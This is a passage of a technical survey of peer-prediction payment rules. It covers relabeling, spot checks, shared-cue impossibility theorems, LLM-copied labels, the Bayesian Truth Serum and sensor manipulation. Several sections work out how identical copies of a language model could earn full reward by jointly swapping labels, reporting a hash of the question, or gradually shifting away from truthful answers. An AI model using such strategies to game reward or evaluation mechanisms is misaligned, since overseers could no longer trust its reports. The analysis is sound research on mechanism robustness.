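The third column applies when the platform has to estimate the matrix from the reports. If both people swap "monkey" and "leopard" throughout, "ape" and "leopard" turn up together in the reports, so the platform treats them as the confusable labels and pays 0.28 again, apart from estimation error. With the known matrix, the platform could pay less for the swap only because it already knew which labels belong together. Without that outside information, every such relabeling earns the same as the truth at any correlation.

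Even with a known matrix, all the ties can appear before the reporters are fully identical. Suppose the two people receive one common signal on a fraction $w$ of photographs and otherwise follow the original table. The entry for "ape" with "monkey" is then $0.01 - 0.1w$, which is negative when $w$ exceeds 0.1. Above that threshold, the correct scoring matrix is the identity, and every joint relabeling earns the same score as the truth. With only two signals, a joint swap ties at any positive correlation. When the reporters are identical, every joint relabeling ties for any set of labels and any frequencies, because they never receive different signals that could show a platform which labels are related.

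Merging labels still reduces the copies' payment. If they write "ape" for both apes and monkeys, their payment falls by $2 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.18$, to 0.48. The entropy of their reports also falls, from 1.57 bits to 0.97. Identical copies have a stronger reason than the two people to keep apes and monkeys apart, since the people can merge them without losing money. But the payment doesn't give the copies a reason to attach the right name to each category.

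### Copies change their reports together

In an equilibrium analysis, only one reporter's strategy changes at a time. If one copy swaps "monkey" and "leopard" while the other reports truthfully, each earns $0.21 - 0.12 - 0.12 = -0.03$ instead of 0.66. People face this risk because they would have to agree on the same swap beforehand to relabel profitably, and if one of them forgot, both would lose.

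For this reason the literature has mostly set relabelings aside. Shnayder and colleagues doubted that relabelings would matter in practice, because they require coordination and pay no more than truthful reporting. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, called them "unnatural and risky" because they need "extreme coordination". They also proved that a platform that doesn't know the reporters' prior beliefs cannot always pay more for truthful reports than for relabeled ones.

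Copies of a model don't need to coordinate because they share one reporting rule, and a change to the model's weights or instructions changes every copy's reports at once. One copy never relabels while the other reports truthfully, so the loss of 0.69 that deters a person doesn't apply. The copies can only switch rules together, and when they do, every relabeling scores the same as truthful reporting.

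Separate reporters can also end up coordinating without planning to. Feng, Yu and Chen (2022), in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, studied two learners who see yes-or-no signals and receive correlated-agreement payments over many rounds. In each round, a learner reports her signal, reverses it, says yes regardless, or says no regardless, favouring whichever option would have earned the most so far. When one learner is truthful and the other reverses, both tend to lose money, and eventually one of them switches. Feng and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions on the signals and the learning algorithms, either both learners end up truthful or both end up reversing.

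Truthful reporting and consistent reversal both count as "truthful convergence", since nobody can tell them apart from the reports alone. One extra fact can be enough to distinguish them. If the platform knows that "yes" signals are more common than "no" signals, a pair that mostly reports "no" must be reversing its signals.

### Reports that have nothing to do with the answer

Relabeled reports preserve the information in the signals, and a platform that learned the code could translate them back. Copies can also discard the information and earn more, because they all see the same question and can match every time by reporting any deterministic function of it.

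One such function is a hash, which turns text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. Suppose the copies report "yes" when the hash of the question is even and "no" when it is odd. About half their reports are then "yes", and the copies always agree. The next table compares this rule with truthful reporting by copies that are never wrong, on questions where the true answer is "yes" 90% of the time.

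| Payment | Truth | Balanced hash |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus-penalty | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Squared determinant, scaled to a maximum of 1 | 0.13 | 1.00 |

The last row uses the scale that Aznag and colleagues chose for the determinant rule. Reporting the hash earns the highest payment any pair of reporters could get, and more than reporters who know every answer earn, although the reports carry no information about the answers. In the earlier example, graders who similarly went by an essay's first word earned only as much as a crowd that was wrong a fifth of the time.

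The truthfulness theorems consider only reports that depend on the task through the reporter's signal, so they don't exclude this rule, which uses a hash of the question's wording. Kong and Schoenebeck assume that reporters can tell questions apart only by their private signals. *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism* (2026) allows more elaborate strategies, in which a reporter looks at all her signals before filling in any report, but these too use only the signals.

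Shuffling the tasks doesn't help either, because a question has the same wording, and therefore the same hash, wherever it appears in the list. Shuffling does defeat schemes based on a task's position. In the payment that Feng and colleagues studied, the penalty compares a report with the peer's report from the previous round, so two reporters who alternate between 1 and 0 in step earn the maximum of 1 in every round without looking at any task. Shnayder and colleagues have each reporter receive the tasks in a separate random order, which puts such a pair out of step.

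If the whole question counted as part of the signal, the data processing inequality would apply to the hash, but it would imply only that no report scores higher than one that passes on the entire question. A yes-or-no report cannot contain the entire question, and the inequality does not rank one yes-or-no summary of it above another.

How much the copies gain from hashing depends on how uneven the true answers are. For the three animal labels, truthful copies earn 0.66 and a balanced three-way hash earns 0.67, so they have little incentive to switch. A platform that knows how often "yes" should occur can also reject reports that split evenly. The copies can then use a hash that gives "yes" for 90% of questions, which passes the check and earns 0.18, the same as truthful reporting. The check removes the hash's advantage but doesn't make truthful reporting pay more, because pay depends only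 on how often each answer is reported.

### Whether truth is the natural choice

One could reasonably reply that a language model already uses "yes" to mean yes, because it learns ordinary word meanings from human text and is later trained to answer questions as asked. It has no reason to switch to a different code that earns the same reward.

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, make a version of this argument for the Bayesian Truth Serum, which they use as a training reward for groups of answers sampled from one model. Under this scoring rule, each reporter gives an answer and predicts how the group will answer. An answer earns more if it is more common than the group predicted. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that, in a large group whose members all follow the same reporting rule, no rule earns a higher score for its answers than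 truthful reporting. For yes-or-no questions, one other rule, always giving the opposite of one's signal, earns the same score.

The paper's answer to the tie between truthful and reversed reporting is that "the starting point selects the truthful profile". A model that has learned to follow instructions begins close to truthful reporting. Any mixture of truth and reversal scores worse than either one, so the model would have to pass through lower scores to reach reversal.

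The bonus-penalty payment also falls and then recovers between honest reporting and consistent reversal. Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally common and each copy independently reverses its answer with probability $m$. Each copy's expected payment is then $(1-2m)^2/2$, which falls from 0.50 at $m = 0$ to zero at $m = 0.5$ and returns to 0.50 at $m = 1$, when every copy always reverses. A model that starts out honest and changes gradually would therefore receive lower payments before it reached consistent reversal.

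This is a good reason to expect a truthful model to stay truthful when the only alternative is a code that earns the same reward, since even a slight preference for ordinary meanings breaks a tie. But that preference comes from the model's earlier training, and the reward does not strengthen it. The reward drops symmetrically between truthful and reversed answers, so a model that started out reversing its answers would be just as hard to shift.

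The valley also depends on copies departing from the truth at different times, but copies that follow a fixed rule depart together. They could reverse their answers on all chemistry questions, then on all history questions. If "yes" and "no" are equally common within each topic, they would earn 0.50 at every stage.

When the true answer is "yes" 90% of the time, the copies can even increase their reward by gradually becoming less truthful. Suppose they start answering "no" to the longest questions whose true answer is "yes". Changing their answers to 10% of all questions raises their reward from 0.18 to 0.32. Changing 40% raises it to 0.50, the same as the balanced hash, while they still answer the other 60% truthfully. A model that samples its answers at random may have trouble making this change in small steps, because its copies would disagree about each question for a while before they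 all switched. But a model that managed it would get a higher reward at each step, and a slight preference for ordinary meanings would no longer be enough to keep it honest.

The Bayesian Truth Serum scores each question separately, so copies gain nothing by balancing their answers across questions. But it gives fully identical copies no incentive either to report truthfully or to misreport. Mytsyk and colleagues show that if every member of a group gives the same answer and confidently predicts that the others will too, each scores zero, whatever the answer is.

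## Proofs that shared cues can pay better than careful work

Even people who differ from one another can match perfectly if they all base their reports on the same obvious feature. Students grading essays, for example, could pass every long one and fail every short one. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, proved that a platform that has only the reports cannot guarantee that careful grading earns a higher reward than relying on such a cue. They proposed having a trusted person grade some of the essays and worked out how often this is necessary.

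### A costly verdict and a free cue

Dasgupta and Ghosh's proof that no equilibrium pays more than careful truthful reporting assumes that each student has only one signal per essay. Gao and colleagues give each student two. The high-quality signal is her considered verdict, which takes effort to reach. "Truthful" here means that she does this work and reports her verdict. The low-quality signal is a shared cue, such as the essay's length or formatting, which she can see without effort. In the simplest version of the model, every student sees the same cue, which is unrelated to the essay's quality.

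In the earlier example, students who were right 80% of the time, with independent errors, each earned 0.18 per essay under the bonus-penalty payment, while those who went by an essay's first word earned 0.50. Students who passed the longer half of the essays would also earn 0.50. If the effort of careful reading offsets 0.05 of a careful student's payment, her net gain is only 0.13.

The students must settle on the same cue, and laboratory studies have produced mixed evidence on whether people coordinate in this way. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2020), in *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth*, acknowledge that a large class might not agree on one superficial feature, but suggest that students who each combine several features, such as length, spelling and vocabulary, could still reach similar estimates. Their 2020 version also allows the cue to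 carry some information about quality, though less than a careful verdict.

### The two theorems

The theorems are about universal rules, which a platform can run with any number of reporters above two and without knowing the joint distribution of the students' signals. The bonus-penalty payment is universal, but Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser's original rule is not, because the platform needs that distribution to calculate what one student's report implies about another's.

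One equilibrium Pareto dominates another if nobody earns less in it and at least one person earns more. The truthful equilibrium is Pareto dominant if it dominates every other equilibrium. Designers of peer prediction rules had been aiming for this property.

According to the first theorem, every universal rule has some setting in which the truthful equilibrium is not Pareto dominant. The proof constructs one.

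1. Take two joint distributions of signals, $F$ and $G$, that the rule can elicit. For each of them, in other words, there is an equilibrium in which everyone reports the signal as observed.
2. Compare the average payments. Suppose $F$ pays every student at least as much as $G$ and pays at least one student more.
3. Imagine a course in which the students' verdicts follow $G$ and the free cue follows $F$. Reporting the cue now Pareto dominates reporting the verdict.
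4. The platform cannot correct for this, because it sees only the reports. In another course $F$ might be the distribution of the verdicts, and the reports would look the same.

If no two distributions rank in this way, the truthful equilibrium doesn't dominate the cue equilibrium either, so the theorem still holds. The proof leaves implicit that each equilibrium must hold even though every student sees both signals. It does if the verdicts and the cue are unrelated, because knowing one then doesn't help a student predict what peers will report about the other.

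The second theorem assumes that verdicts take effort and the cue is free. Every universal rule then has some setting in which reporting the cue Pareto dominates truthful reporting. This time $F$ and $G$ can be the same distribution. Suppose the students' first impressions of the handwriting agree exactly as often as their careful verdicts do, on 68% of essays. Either way of grading earns 0.18, but careful reading costs 0.05, which leaves the careful students with 0.13. Because the two ways of grading earn the same amount, careful students would be worse off at any positive cost.

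### What the theorems leave standing

Careful truthful reporting can still be an equilibrium. If a student's peers all report their verdicts and she reports an unrelated cue, her bonus-penalty payment averages zero, less than the 0.13 she would gain by reading.

Careful grading is also the best-paid equilibrium in some courses. If careful graders are right 95% of the time, with independent errors, each earns 0.405 per essay, or 0.355 after the cost of reading. If the best free cue splits the essays in half but students agree on it only 70% of the time, using it pays 0.20, so careful work pays more. The theorems rule out a guarantee that careful work pays best in every course, but they don't show how common the exceptions are.

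These proofs also don't apply to a platform that has separate information about the cue. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a rule by Kong and Schoenebeck under which the platform collects the cue as well as the verdict and makes payment conditional on the cue. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) assumes that the platform already has samples of low-effort answers.

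### How often a platform has to check

Gao and colleagues propose spot checks. With probability $p$, the platform gets a trusted report on an essay, perhaps from a teaching assistant, and scores the student against it. Otherwise it pays her a flat amount $W$. Write $c$ for the cost of reading carefully, $s_1$ for the expected check score of a student who reads and reports her verdict, and $s_0$ for the best expected check score she can get without reading. Careful work pays at least as well as the cue if

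$$p\,s_1 + (1-p)W - c \;\ge\; p\,s_0 + (1-p)W.$$

The flat payment is the same on both sides and drops out, which leaves

$$p \;\ge\; \frac{c}{s_1 - s_0}.$$

Suppose the assistant is always right and the platform calculates the check score like the bonus-penalty payment, with the assistant as the peer. A careful student who is right 80% of the time scores 0.30. If longer essays are slightly better on average, a student who goes by length instead of reading might be right 55% of the time and score 0.05. With a reading cost of 0.05, the smallest sufficient probability of a check is $0.05/(0.30-0.05) = 0.20$. If the assistant checks exactly one essay in five, the student is indifferent between reading and going by length. If the assistant checks more, she prefers to read.

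No other student's report appears in the calculation, so careful, truthful reporting is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best whatever the rest of the class does. But if the effort of reading outweighed a reward of 0.25, even checking every essay would not make careful reading worthwhile. Gao and colleagues report that a peer-grading system of this kind worked well over three years in a large class.

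A platform needs fewer checks if it varies them with the grade. *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown, 2019) considers a class where 80% of essays are good, everyone who reads an essay judges it correctly 90% of the time, and a student earns a reward only when the platform checks her and her grade matches the assistant's. A student who always types "pass" matches 74% of the time, and one who reads matches 82% of the time. Because the difference is so small, a platform that checks every grade at the same rate must check half of all reports to make reading worthwhile, even when the reward is worth 25 times the effort of reading.

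The optimal scheme instead checks about 10% of the passes and 29% of the fails. Always typing "pass" then earns much less, because the platform rarely checks a pass and the student gets nothing without a check. With three graders per essay, the assistant marks 18% of essays instead of 50%. The saving shrinks with more graders per essay, because at least one of them is more likely to report a fail. With ten graders, the assistant marks 23%.

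### Why peer payments can add to the checking

Gao and colleagues compared paying a flat amount for unchecked essays with paying for agreement between peers. They found that paying for agreement can increase the number of checks the platform needs, so the flat payment is not necessarily wasteful.

Let $z_1$ be the average peer payment when everyone reports verdicts, and $z_0$ the average when everyone reports the cue. The truthful equilibrium pays at least as much as the cue equilibrium if

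$$p\,(s_1 - s_0) \;\ge\; c + (1-p)(z_0 - z_1).$$

The last term is zero under flat payment. With peer payments, the checks have to offset both the cost of reading and whatever extra a reporter earns by using the cue on unchecked essays. In the running example, $z_1$ is 0.18 and $z_0$ is 0.50, so the condition becomes $0.25p \ge 0.05 + 0.32(1-p)$, and the platform has to check 65% of reports instead of the 20% required under flat payment.

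It could also check so often that reporting the cue is no longer an equilibrium, but that takes even more checks here. A lone careful student in a class that grades by length gets a peer payment of only 0.03, so she gives up 0.47 on every unchecked essay. Reading becomes worthwhile for her only when the chance of a check reaches 72%.

Gao and colleagues proved a general result about peer payment rules under which, if reading took no effort and there were no spot checks, the cue equilibrium would exist and Pareto dominate the truthful one. When such a rule is combined with spot checks, making the truthful equilibrium Pareto dominant takes at least as much checking as flat payment needs, however much effort reading takes. They found that all the universal rules they knew of, including output agreement and the bonus-penalty payment, meet the condition when students share the cue perfectly and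 each value of the cue is equally common. A hash of the essay's title would provide such a cue.

The condition fails in the course with 95% accurate graders and a noisy cue. In that course, the truthful equilibrium pays graders the most even without checks, so peer payments save the assistant's time.

The comparison is also a demanding test of peer prediction, because it requires the truthful equilibrium to pay the most. If a class starts out honest and nobody organizes a switch, the bonus-penalty payment needs no checks, even in the example where the combined scheme required 65%. A careful student among careful peers keeps 0.13 after subtracting the effort of reading, but would get only 0.03 by grading by length. The 65% figure matters for a class that may already grade by the cue or could easily start to.

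### A reply to the comparison

In *Spot Check Equivalence*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) dispute the claim in the 2016 paper's subtitle that peer prediction "makes things worse". They point out that Gao and colleagues hold the size of the payments fixed. A platform that multiplies its check scores by ten can cut how often it must check from 20% to 2%. This is correct, but it doesn't reverse the ranking in the example, because the combined scheme still needs 13% with the larger check scores and the same peer payments. Multiplying the reward also isn't always possible. Zarkoob and colleagues note that in a course the reward is often a fixed share of the grade.

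Two of the other objections are stronger. The 2016 model adds up payments essay by essay, but a tournament, which ranks students by total score and pays by rank, usually gets more effort for the same money. The theorem's condition also assumes that the cue beats honest work even before counting the cost of effort, so Xu and colleagues find it unsurprising that peer payments then fail to help.

Their own simulations are much more favorable to peer prediction. They simulated 50 reporters who each labelled 50 of 500 tasks, and asked what rate of spot checks would motivate effort equally well. At a moderate level of effort, output agreement did better than checking 60% of tasks, and correlated agreement did slightly worse than checking 50%. But simulated reporters who make no effort answer randomly and independently, so they have no shared cue to report. The simulations therefore measure how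 well peer payments motivate effort when the problem in the theorems is absent.

Xu and colleagues accept that signals that take little effort to observe may still be a very strong criticism of peer prediction. Their example is people who label chatbot answers for training. Labelers can judge whether an answer sounds authoritative much more easily than whether it is true, and labels based on how it sounds could train a model to make things up.

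### When the trusted evaluator shares the error

Gao and colleagues assume that trusted reports are noisy but unbiased, and Zarkoob and colleagues assume that the assistant's errors are independent of the students'. An assistant with a hundred essays to mark may also be influenced by length. Suppose she grades a randomly chosen fraction of the essays by length and grades the rest correctly. The other numbers are the same as before.

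| Essays the assistant grades by length | Check score for reading | Check score for going by length | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | 0.05 | 20% |
| 10% | 0.27 | 0.10 | 28% |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.14 | 47% |
| 30% | 0.22 | 0.19 | no rate is enough |
| 40% | 0.19 | 0.23 | no rate is enough |

In the last row the checks themselves pay more for the cue than for careful work, so additional checking makes the incentive worse.

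Expert evaluators responded to length in an experiment reported in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2023). The researchers padded ten reviews of papers submitted to NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, from an average of 268 words to 755 without adding content. They randomly assigned 458 experienced reviewers to rate either an original or a padded version, and the padded versions scored 0.56 points higher on a seven-point scale. The difference was 0.39 points among the 124 evaluators who had served as meta-reviewers. Meta-reviewers oversee other reviewers, so they most resemble a trusted evaluator. The evaluators in this experiment rated reviews, not student essays, but length is one of the cues Gao and colleagues had in mind.

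An assistant can also share the students' honest mistakes, for example if she learned the wrong date from the same lecturer. Suppose her errors coincide exactly with those of a class that is right 80% of the time. When she checks the reports, careful students score 0.50, students who go by length score 0.03, and the platform needs to check only 11% of reports. The scheme now rewards effort better than before, but the student who is right 95% of the time still scores only 0.27, the same as when she was paired with the crowd.

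Adding checkers doesn't help if they all have the same bias. A platform that starts undecided about a label and treats each checker as independent and 80% reliable will be 99.9% confident in the label after five approvals. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, prove that a platform that updates this way can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label when a shared bias persists from one check to the next. If the bias makes checkers as likely to approve the wrong label as a correct one, the platform cannot tell the two apart, however many checks it runs.

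Asking someone to label the item afresh, instead of asking whether the existing label is acceptable, can sometimes distinguish a correct label from a shared bias. Yang and colleagues' method chooses between these two checks by tracking the probability of a shared bias together with the probability that the label is correct. But it can make the best choice only if the bias's effect on each kind of check is known in advance.

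## Payment rules that discount shared information

The impossibility theorems apply to a platform that has only the reports. If the platform also knows something about what the reporters have in common, it can leave that shared information out of the payment. How well this works depends on how complete the platform's knowledge is.

### Paying for what the cues leave out

In *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, Kong and Schoenebeck (2018) ask each student to judge an essay's quality and, optionally, to report her impressions of features that take less effort to judge. In their example, an essay can be long or short, well or badly written, and good or bad. Length is unrelated to the other two features, while writing and quality match in 80% of essays. Every student sees the length correctly. A student who looks at the writing judges it correctly 90% of the time, and one who reads carefully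 judges the quality correctly 70% of the time. Given the essay's features, the students' mistakes are independent.

The table shows the mutual information between one student's reports and those of a peer who reports on all three features. It uses natural logarithms, so one bit is 0.693 nats. The columns split the total using the chain rule.

| What the student reports | Peer's view of length | Peer's view of writing, given length | Peer's view of quality, given length and writing | Total |
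|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.6931 | 0 | 0 | 0.6931 |
| Length and writing | 0.6931 | 0.2218 | 0.0041 | 0.9190 |
| Length, writing and quality | 0.6931 | 0.2259 | 0.0115 | 0.9305 |

A student who skips the careful reading still gets 0.9190 of a possible 0.9305, or almost 99%. About three quarters of the total comes from length, which carries no information about quality. The difference is much clearer in the quality column, where the student gets 0.0115 with careful reading and 0.0041 without it. The lower figure is above zero because the peer sometimes misjudges the writing, so a second opinion on the writing still helps a little to predict the peer's view of the quality.

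Kong and Schoenebeck's hierarchical payment gives each column its own weight:

$$\sum_m \alpha_m\, I\big(\text{her reports};\,X_2^{m} \mid X_2^{\text{below } m}\big).$$

Here $X_2^m$ is the peer's report on feature $m$, and "below $m$" means the features easier to judge. The data processing inequality still holds after conditioning on the peer's view of the easier features, so a student cannot raise any term by misreporting.

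The platform can put a tiny weight on length and a large one on quality. Kong and Schoenebeck calculate the cheapest weights for a class with two quick graders, who need 2 units of effort to judge the writing and 5 to judge the quality, and eight slower ones, who need 4 and 10. The weights are about 424 for quality, 0.56 for writing and almost nothing for length. A quick grader then earns just over 5 for reading carefully and 1.86 for judging only the writing, so she reads carefully. The slower graders would earn too little to make up for their effort, so they don't take part. If the platform used the same weight for length, writing and quality, it would have to pay each quick grader about 243 to make careful reading worthwhile, mostly for reporting the length.

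The scheme assumes that people who put in more effort or have more expertise know what people with less would think. This is plausible for essays, since a student who has read one closely also knows how long it is and how well it is written, but less plausible when an expert has never come across a popular misconception.

In the earlier example, the student who could predict the crowd's verdict gained nothing by adding her own. Under the hierarchical payment, she does gain if another student has also read the essay. If nobody else reports on quality, the platform has nothing to compare her verdict with. Kong and Schoenebeck therefore require weights that make the most demanding work worthwhile for at least two people.

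The platform also has to list the cues, and if it omits one, it can pay a lot for reports that have nothing to do with quality. Suppose every grader enters "good" in the quality box when the title has an even number of letters, and this splits the essays in half. Length and writing don't predict which half an essay falls in, so each grader earns 0.693 × 424, or about 294. As with the hash of a question's wording, the truthfulness result doesn't cover this strategy.

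### Conditioning on a sample of the shared source

If workers copy their answers from a chatbot, the platform can collect the chatbot's answers to the same tasks. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) developed this idea in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* for paid tasks such as labelling comments as toxic. A worker in a hurry may paste the comment into a language model and submit its answer instead of using her own judgement. The platform needs its own sample of the model's answers, but careful workers don't need to know what the model would answer, as they do in Kong and Schoenebeck's scheme.

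The rule is a version of correlated agreement:

1. The platform has a language model answer the tasks and sorts them into groups by the model's answer.
2. Within each group, it builds a scoring matrix from the workers' reports, as in ordinary correlated agreement.
3. For each task a worker has done, it picks a random peer who did the same task and adds 1 if their reports agree.
4. It subtracts 1 if the worker's report on that task agrees with the same peer's report on a randomly chosen task in the same group.
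5. It averages the results within each group, then combines the groups in proportion to their size.

Two workers who always submit the model's answer give the same report on every task in a group. Their reports match across different tasks as often as on shared ones, so the penalty cancels the bonus.

Suppose the students in the fully correlated crowd from the earlier example copied their verdicts from a chatbot that is right 80% of the time, and that everyone else makes independent mistakes.

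| Pair | No conditioning | Platform has the copied verdicts | Platform's sample matches the copied verdicts 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copiers | 0.50 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Two careful students, each right 80% of the time | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Two accurate students, each right 95% of the time | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Accurate student and copier | 0.27 | 0 | 0.10 |

With the exact verdicts, copying earns nothing and more accurate pairs earn more. The last column describes a platform that asks the chatbot again and gets a different verdict on a random tenth of the essays. The copiers then share information that the platform's sample lacks, so they again earn more than the careful students. In this example, careful work earns more than copying only if the sample matches the copied verdicts at least 93% of the time.

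Zhang and colleagues' main theorem makes two assumptions about a worker's copied answer, for someone who already has the platform's sample. The copied answer must provide almost no further information about the truth. It must also have almost no further connection to another worker's copied answer once the truth is known. Let $\epsilon_i$ and $\epsilon_j$ be the largest departures from independence that the first assumption allows for the two workers, and $\epsilon$ the largest that the second allows. With $k$ possible labels, define

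$$\hat\epsilon = k^2(\epsilon + \epsilon_i + \epsilon_j) + k^3(\epsilon_i + \epsilon_j).$$

The theorem measures the mutual information between two careful verdicts, given the sample, by summing the absolute values of $\Delta$. If this sum exceeds $\hat\epsilon$ and the platform knows the correct scoring matrix, careful honest work earns more than guessing or copying on some of the tasks. No other strategy can beat careful honest work by more than $\hat\epsilon$.

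The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of labels grows. If all three departures are 0.01, $\hat\epsilon$ is 0.28 for two labels and 3.25 for five. With five labels the mutual information cannot exceed 1.6, so the theorem's condition fails.

Zhang and colleagues also show that some such limit on leftover correlation is necessary. Suppose that, even given the truth and the platform's sample, the probability of some pair of copied answers differs by $d$ from what independence would imply, where $d$ is at most a quarter. They construct such a case in which two workers gain at least $8d^2$ by not reporting their careful verdicts, which is 0.08 when $d$ is 0.1. In this case, a careful verdict predicts the peer's verdict perfectly only when it is 0, and a copied answer is reliable only when it is 1. The workers do better by reporting 0 when their own verdict and the copied answer are both 0,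 and 1 otherwise.

Workers who do this have already put in the effort of reading, so the strategy makes little sense for someone trying to save time. Zhang and colleagues think it more realistic to guard against workers who answer some tasks honestly and guess or copy on the rest. That requires only a weaker condition: conditional on the platform's sample, two careful verdicts must have more mutual information than either two copied answers or a copied answer and a careful verdict. The best-paid combination of these simple strategies is always two careful workers, two copiers, or one of each, so careful work pays best under this condition.

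In the last column of the table, the accurate students meet the weaker condition, since 0.31 is more than both 0.18 and 0.10. The students who are right 80% of the time don't meet it, because two copiers earn more than they do. In Zhang and colleagues' labelling data, the strict assumptions mostly failed, but the weaker condition generally held when the platform sampled the same model that the copiers used.

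Copiers might also distort the scoring matrix if the platform learns it from their reports. But Zhang and colleagues prove that if the sample accounts for all the correlation in the copied answers, no strategy can earn more than careful workers would with the correct matrix, whatever matrix the platform learns.

*Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* applies the same idea to written reviews. A language model estimates how much one review helps predict another for someone who has already read a synopsis of the work, so a reviewer who only paraphrases the synopsis earns little more than one who makes no effort. This guarantee assumes the model accurately predicts what careful reviewers would write.

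### Answers that are more common than people predicted

Sometimes the platform doesn't know what the shared mistake is, but some reporters do. Kong and Schoenebeck give the example of asking which US state is closest to Africa. Most people guess Florida, but the answer is Maine. A reporter who knows this probably also knows that most people will say Florida, and any rule that pays for agreement gives her a reason to say it too.

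Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, ask each person to answer a question and predict how others will answer. They then choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, which more people give than the group predicted. Suppose 70% of people answer Florida and expect 95% to agree, while the other 30% answer Maine and expect 75% to answer Florida. The average prediction is then 89% for Florida and 11% for Maine. The rule selects Maine because its actual share, 30%, is higher than predicted.

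The Bayesian Truth Serum bases payment on this comparison. In the version that Mytsyk and colleagues use, each person's score for her answer is the logarithm of the ratio of that answer's actual share to the geometric mean of its predicted shares. She also loses points for an inaccurate prediction. The numbers above give the following scores in bits.

| Answer | Score for the answer | Score for the prediction | Total |
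|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | −0.34 | −0.47 | −0.81 |
| Maine | 1.89 | −0.01 | 1.88 |

Output agreement would pay more for the answer "Florida", because 70% of the other answers match it. Under a rule that discounts shared information, the minority who know the correct answer earn more.

Prelec and colleagues explain why the rule works by treating each person's answer as the toss of a biased coin. In a survey that asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, suppose 60% of people would say yes if it isn't the capital and 90% would if it is. People know both percentages but not which case they are in, so they predict a percentage between the two. The capital is Harrisburg, so 60% say yes. This is fewer than people predicted, which makes "no" surprisingly popular.

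Their theorem for yes-or-no questions generalises this argument. A larger share of people give an answer when it is correct than when it is wrong. Each person's prediction is an average of those two shares, weighted by how likely she thinks each case is. Her prediction for the correct answer therefore cannot exceed the actual share, and it is too low if she has any doubt. The average prediction for the correct answer is too low unless everyone gives that answer.

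The predictions are essential because votes and confidence levels alone can't identify the correct answer. Prelec and colleagues construct two questions on which two thirds of people vote yes. On both, the yes voters are two thirds sure and the no voters five sixths sure, but the correct answer is no to the first question and yes to the second. Only the predictions differ, with people expecting on average that 81% will vote yes on the first question and 42% on the second.

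The rule also worked reasonably well with real people. Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, it made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote. The reduction was 48% on the capitals but only 14% on general knowledge, where people mostly predicted that others' answers would split fairly evenly.

The art questions show how the surprisingly popular rule discounts shared information. Professionals know that few artworks sell for more than $30,000. When a work was worth $100,000, an average professional had a 30% chance of pricing it above $30,000, but the majority did so only 10% of the time. Each person's vote reflected the same background belief about prices, so a majority vote counted that belief once per person. The surprisingly popular rule classified a work as expensive when about 25% of people did, instead of requiring 50%.

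All of this depends on an informed minority. In Scientific American's *Hive Mind*, Prelec describes a crowd in which some evidence is widely known and other evidence is concentrated in small groups. If everyone learned the same false fact and nobody knows better, no group's answers could come as a surprise. The theorem also assumes that people's signals are independent given the correct answer, and that people understand how answers would be distributed for each possible correct answer.

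Identical copies all give the same answer, so they have no informed minority either. If they predict less than full agreement, their answer is surprisingly popular whether it is right or wrong. If they predict full agreement, the actual and predicted shares are equal, so the rule cannot select an answer.

Randomly sampled answers from one model vary, but a sample that gives the minority answer has no evidence that the others lack. Mytsyk and colleagues treat the samples as draws from the model's belief, which they note may differ from the correct answer. Comparing actual with predicted frequencies then tests how well the model anticipates its own answers. A mixed group of models could include an informed minority, but Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, found that such groups rarely do.

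### Sensors that respond to the same trick by different amounts

When reports are numerical, a platform can sometimes detect a shared influence from the pattern of the readings. Carbon credit schemes pay landowners for storing carbon in their soil, and some estimate the amount from the light the soil reflects. Drier soil usually gives higher estimates, so an owner can dry a site before the measurement and get paid for carbon that isn't there. The sensor operators report what they measure, but all their readings are too high.

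Song, Rolandi and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction*, write the reading of sensor $i$ as

$$Y_i = \theta + \alpha_i s + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $\theta$ is the true carbon content, $s$ is the amount of manipulation, $\alpha_i$ is the sensor's sensitivity to it and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. Suppose two noiseless sensors have sensitivities of 1 and 0.4 and read 30 and 24 grams of carbon per kilogram of soil. The only solution is $\theta = 20$ and $s = 10$, so the owner has manipulated the site. If both sensors had a sensitivity of 1, they would both read 30, exactly as they would at an honest site with 30 grams.

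Song and colleagues prove that the platform can identify and deter manipulation if and only if the sensitivities are not all equal. If they are all equal, manipulating a site produces the same distribution of reports as having more carbon, so a rule that uses only the reports must pay the same in both cases. If such a rule never pays an honest owner less for having more carbon, a dishonest owner loses nothing by manipulating. Payments between the sensors' operators don't help, because they depend only on the differences between readings, which a common shift leaves unchanged.

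If the sensitivities differ, the platform can estimate $\theta$ and $s$ together by weighted least squares. It pays for the estimated carbon, which manipulation doesn't change on average, and charges a penalty that rises with the estimated manipulation. The proof assumes that the operators report truthfully and don't collude, and that the platform knows each sensor's sensitivity and noise level in advance.

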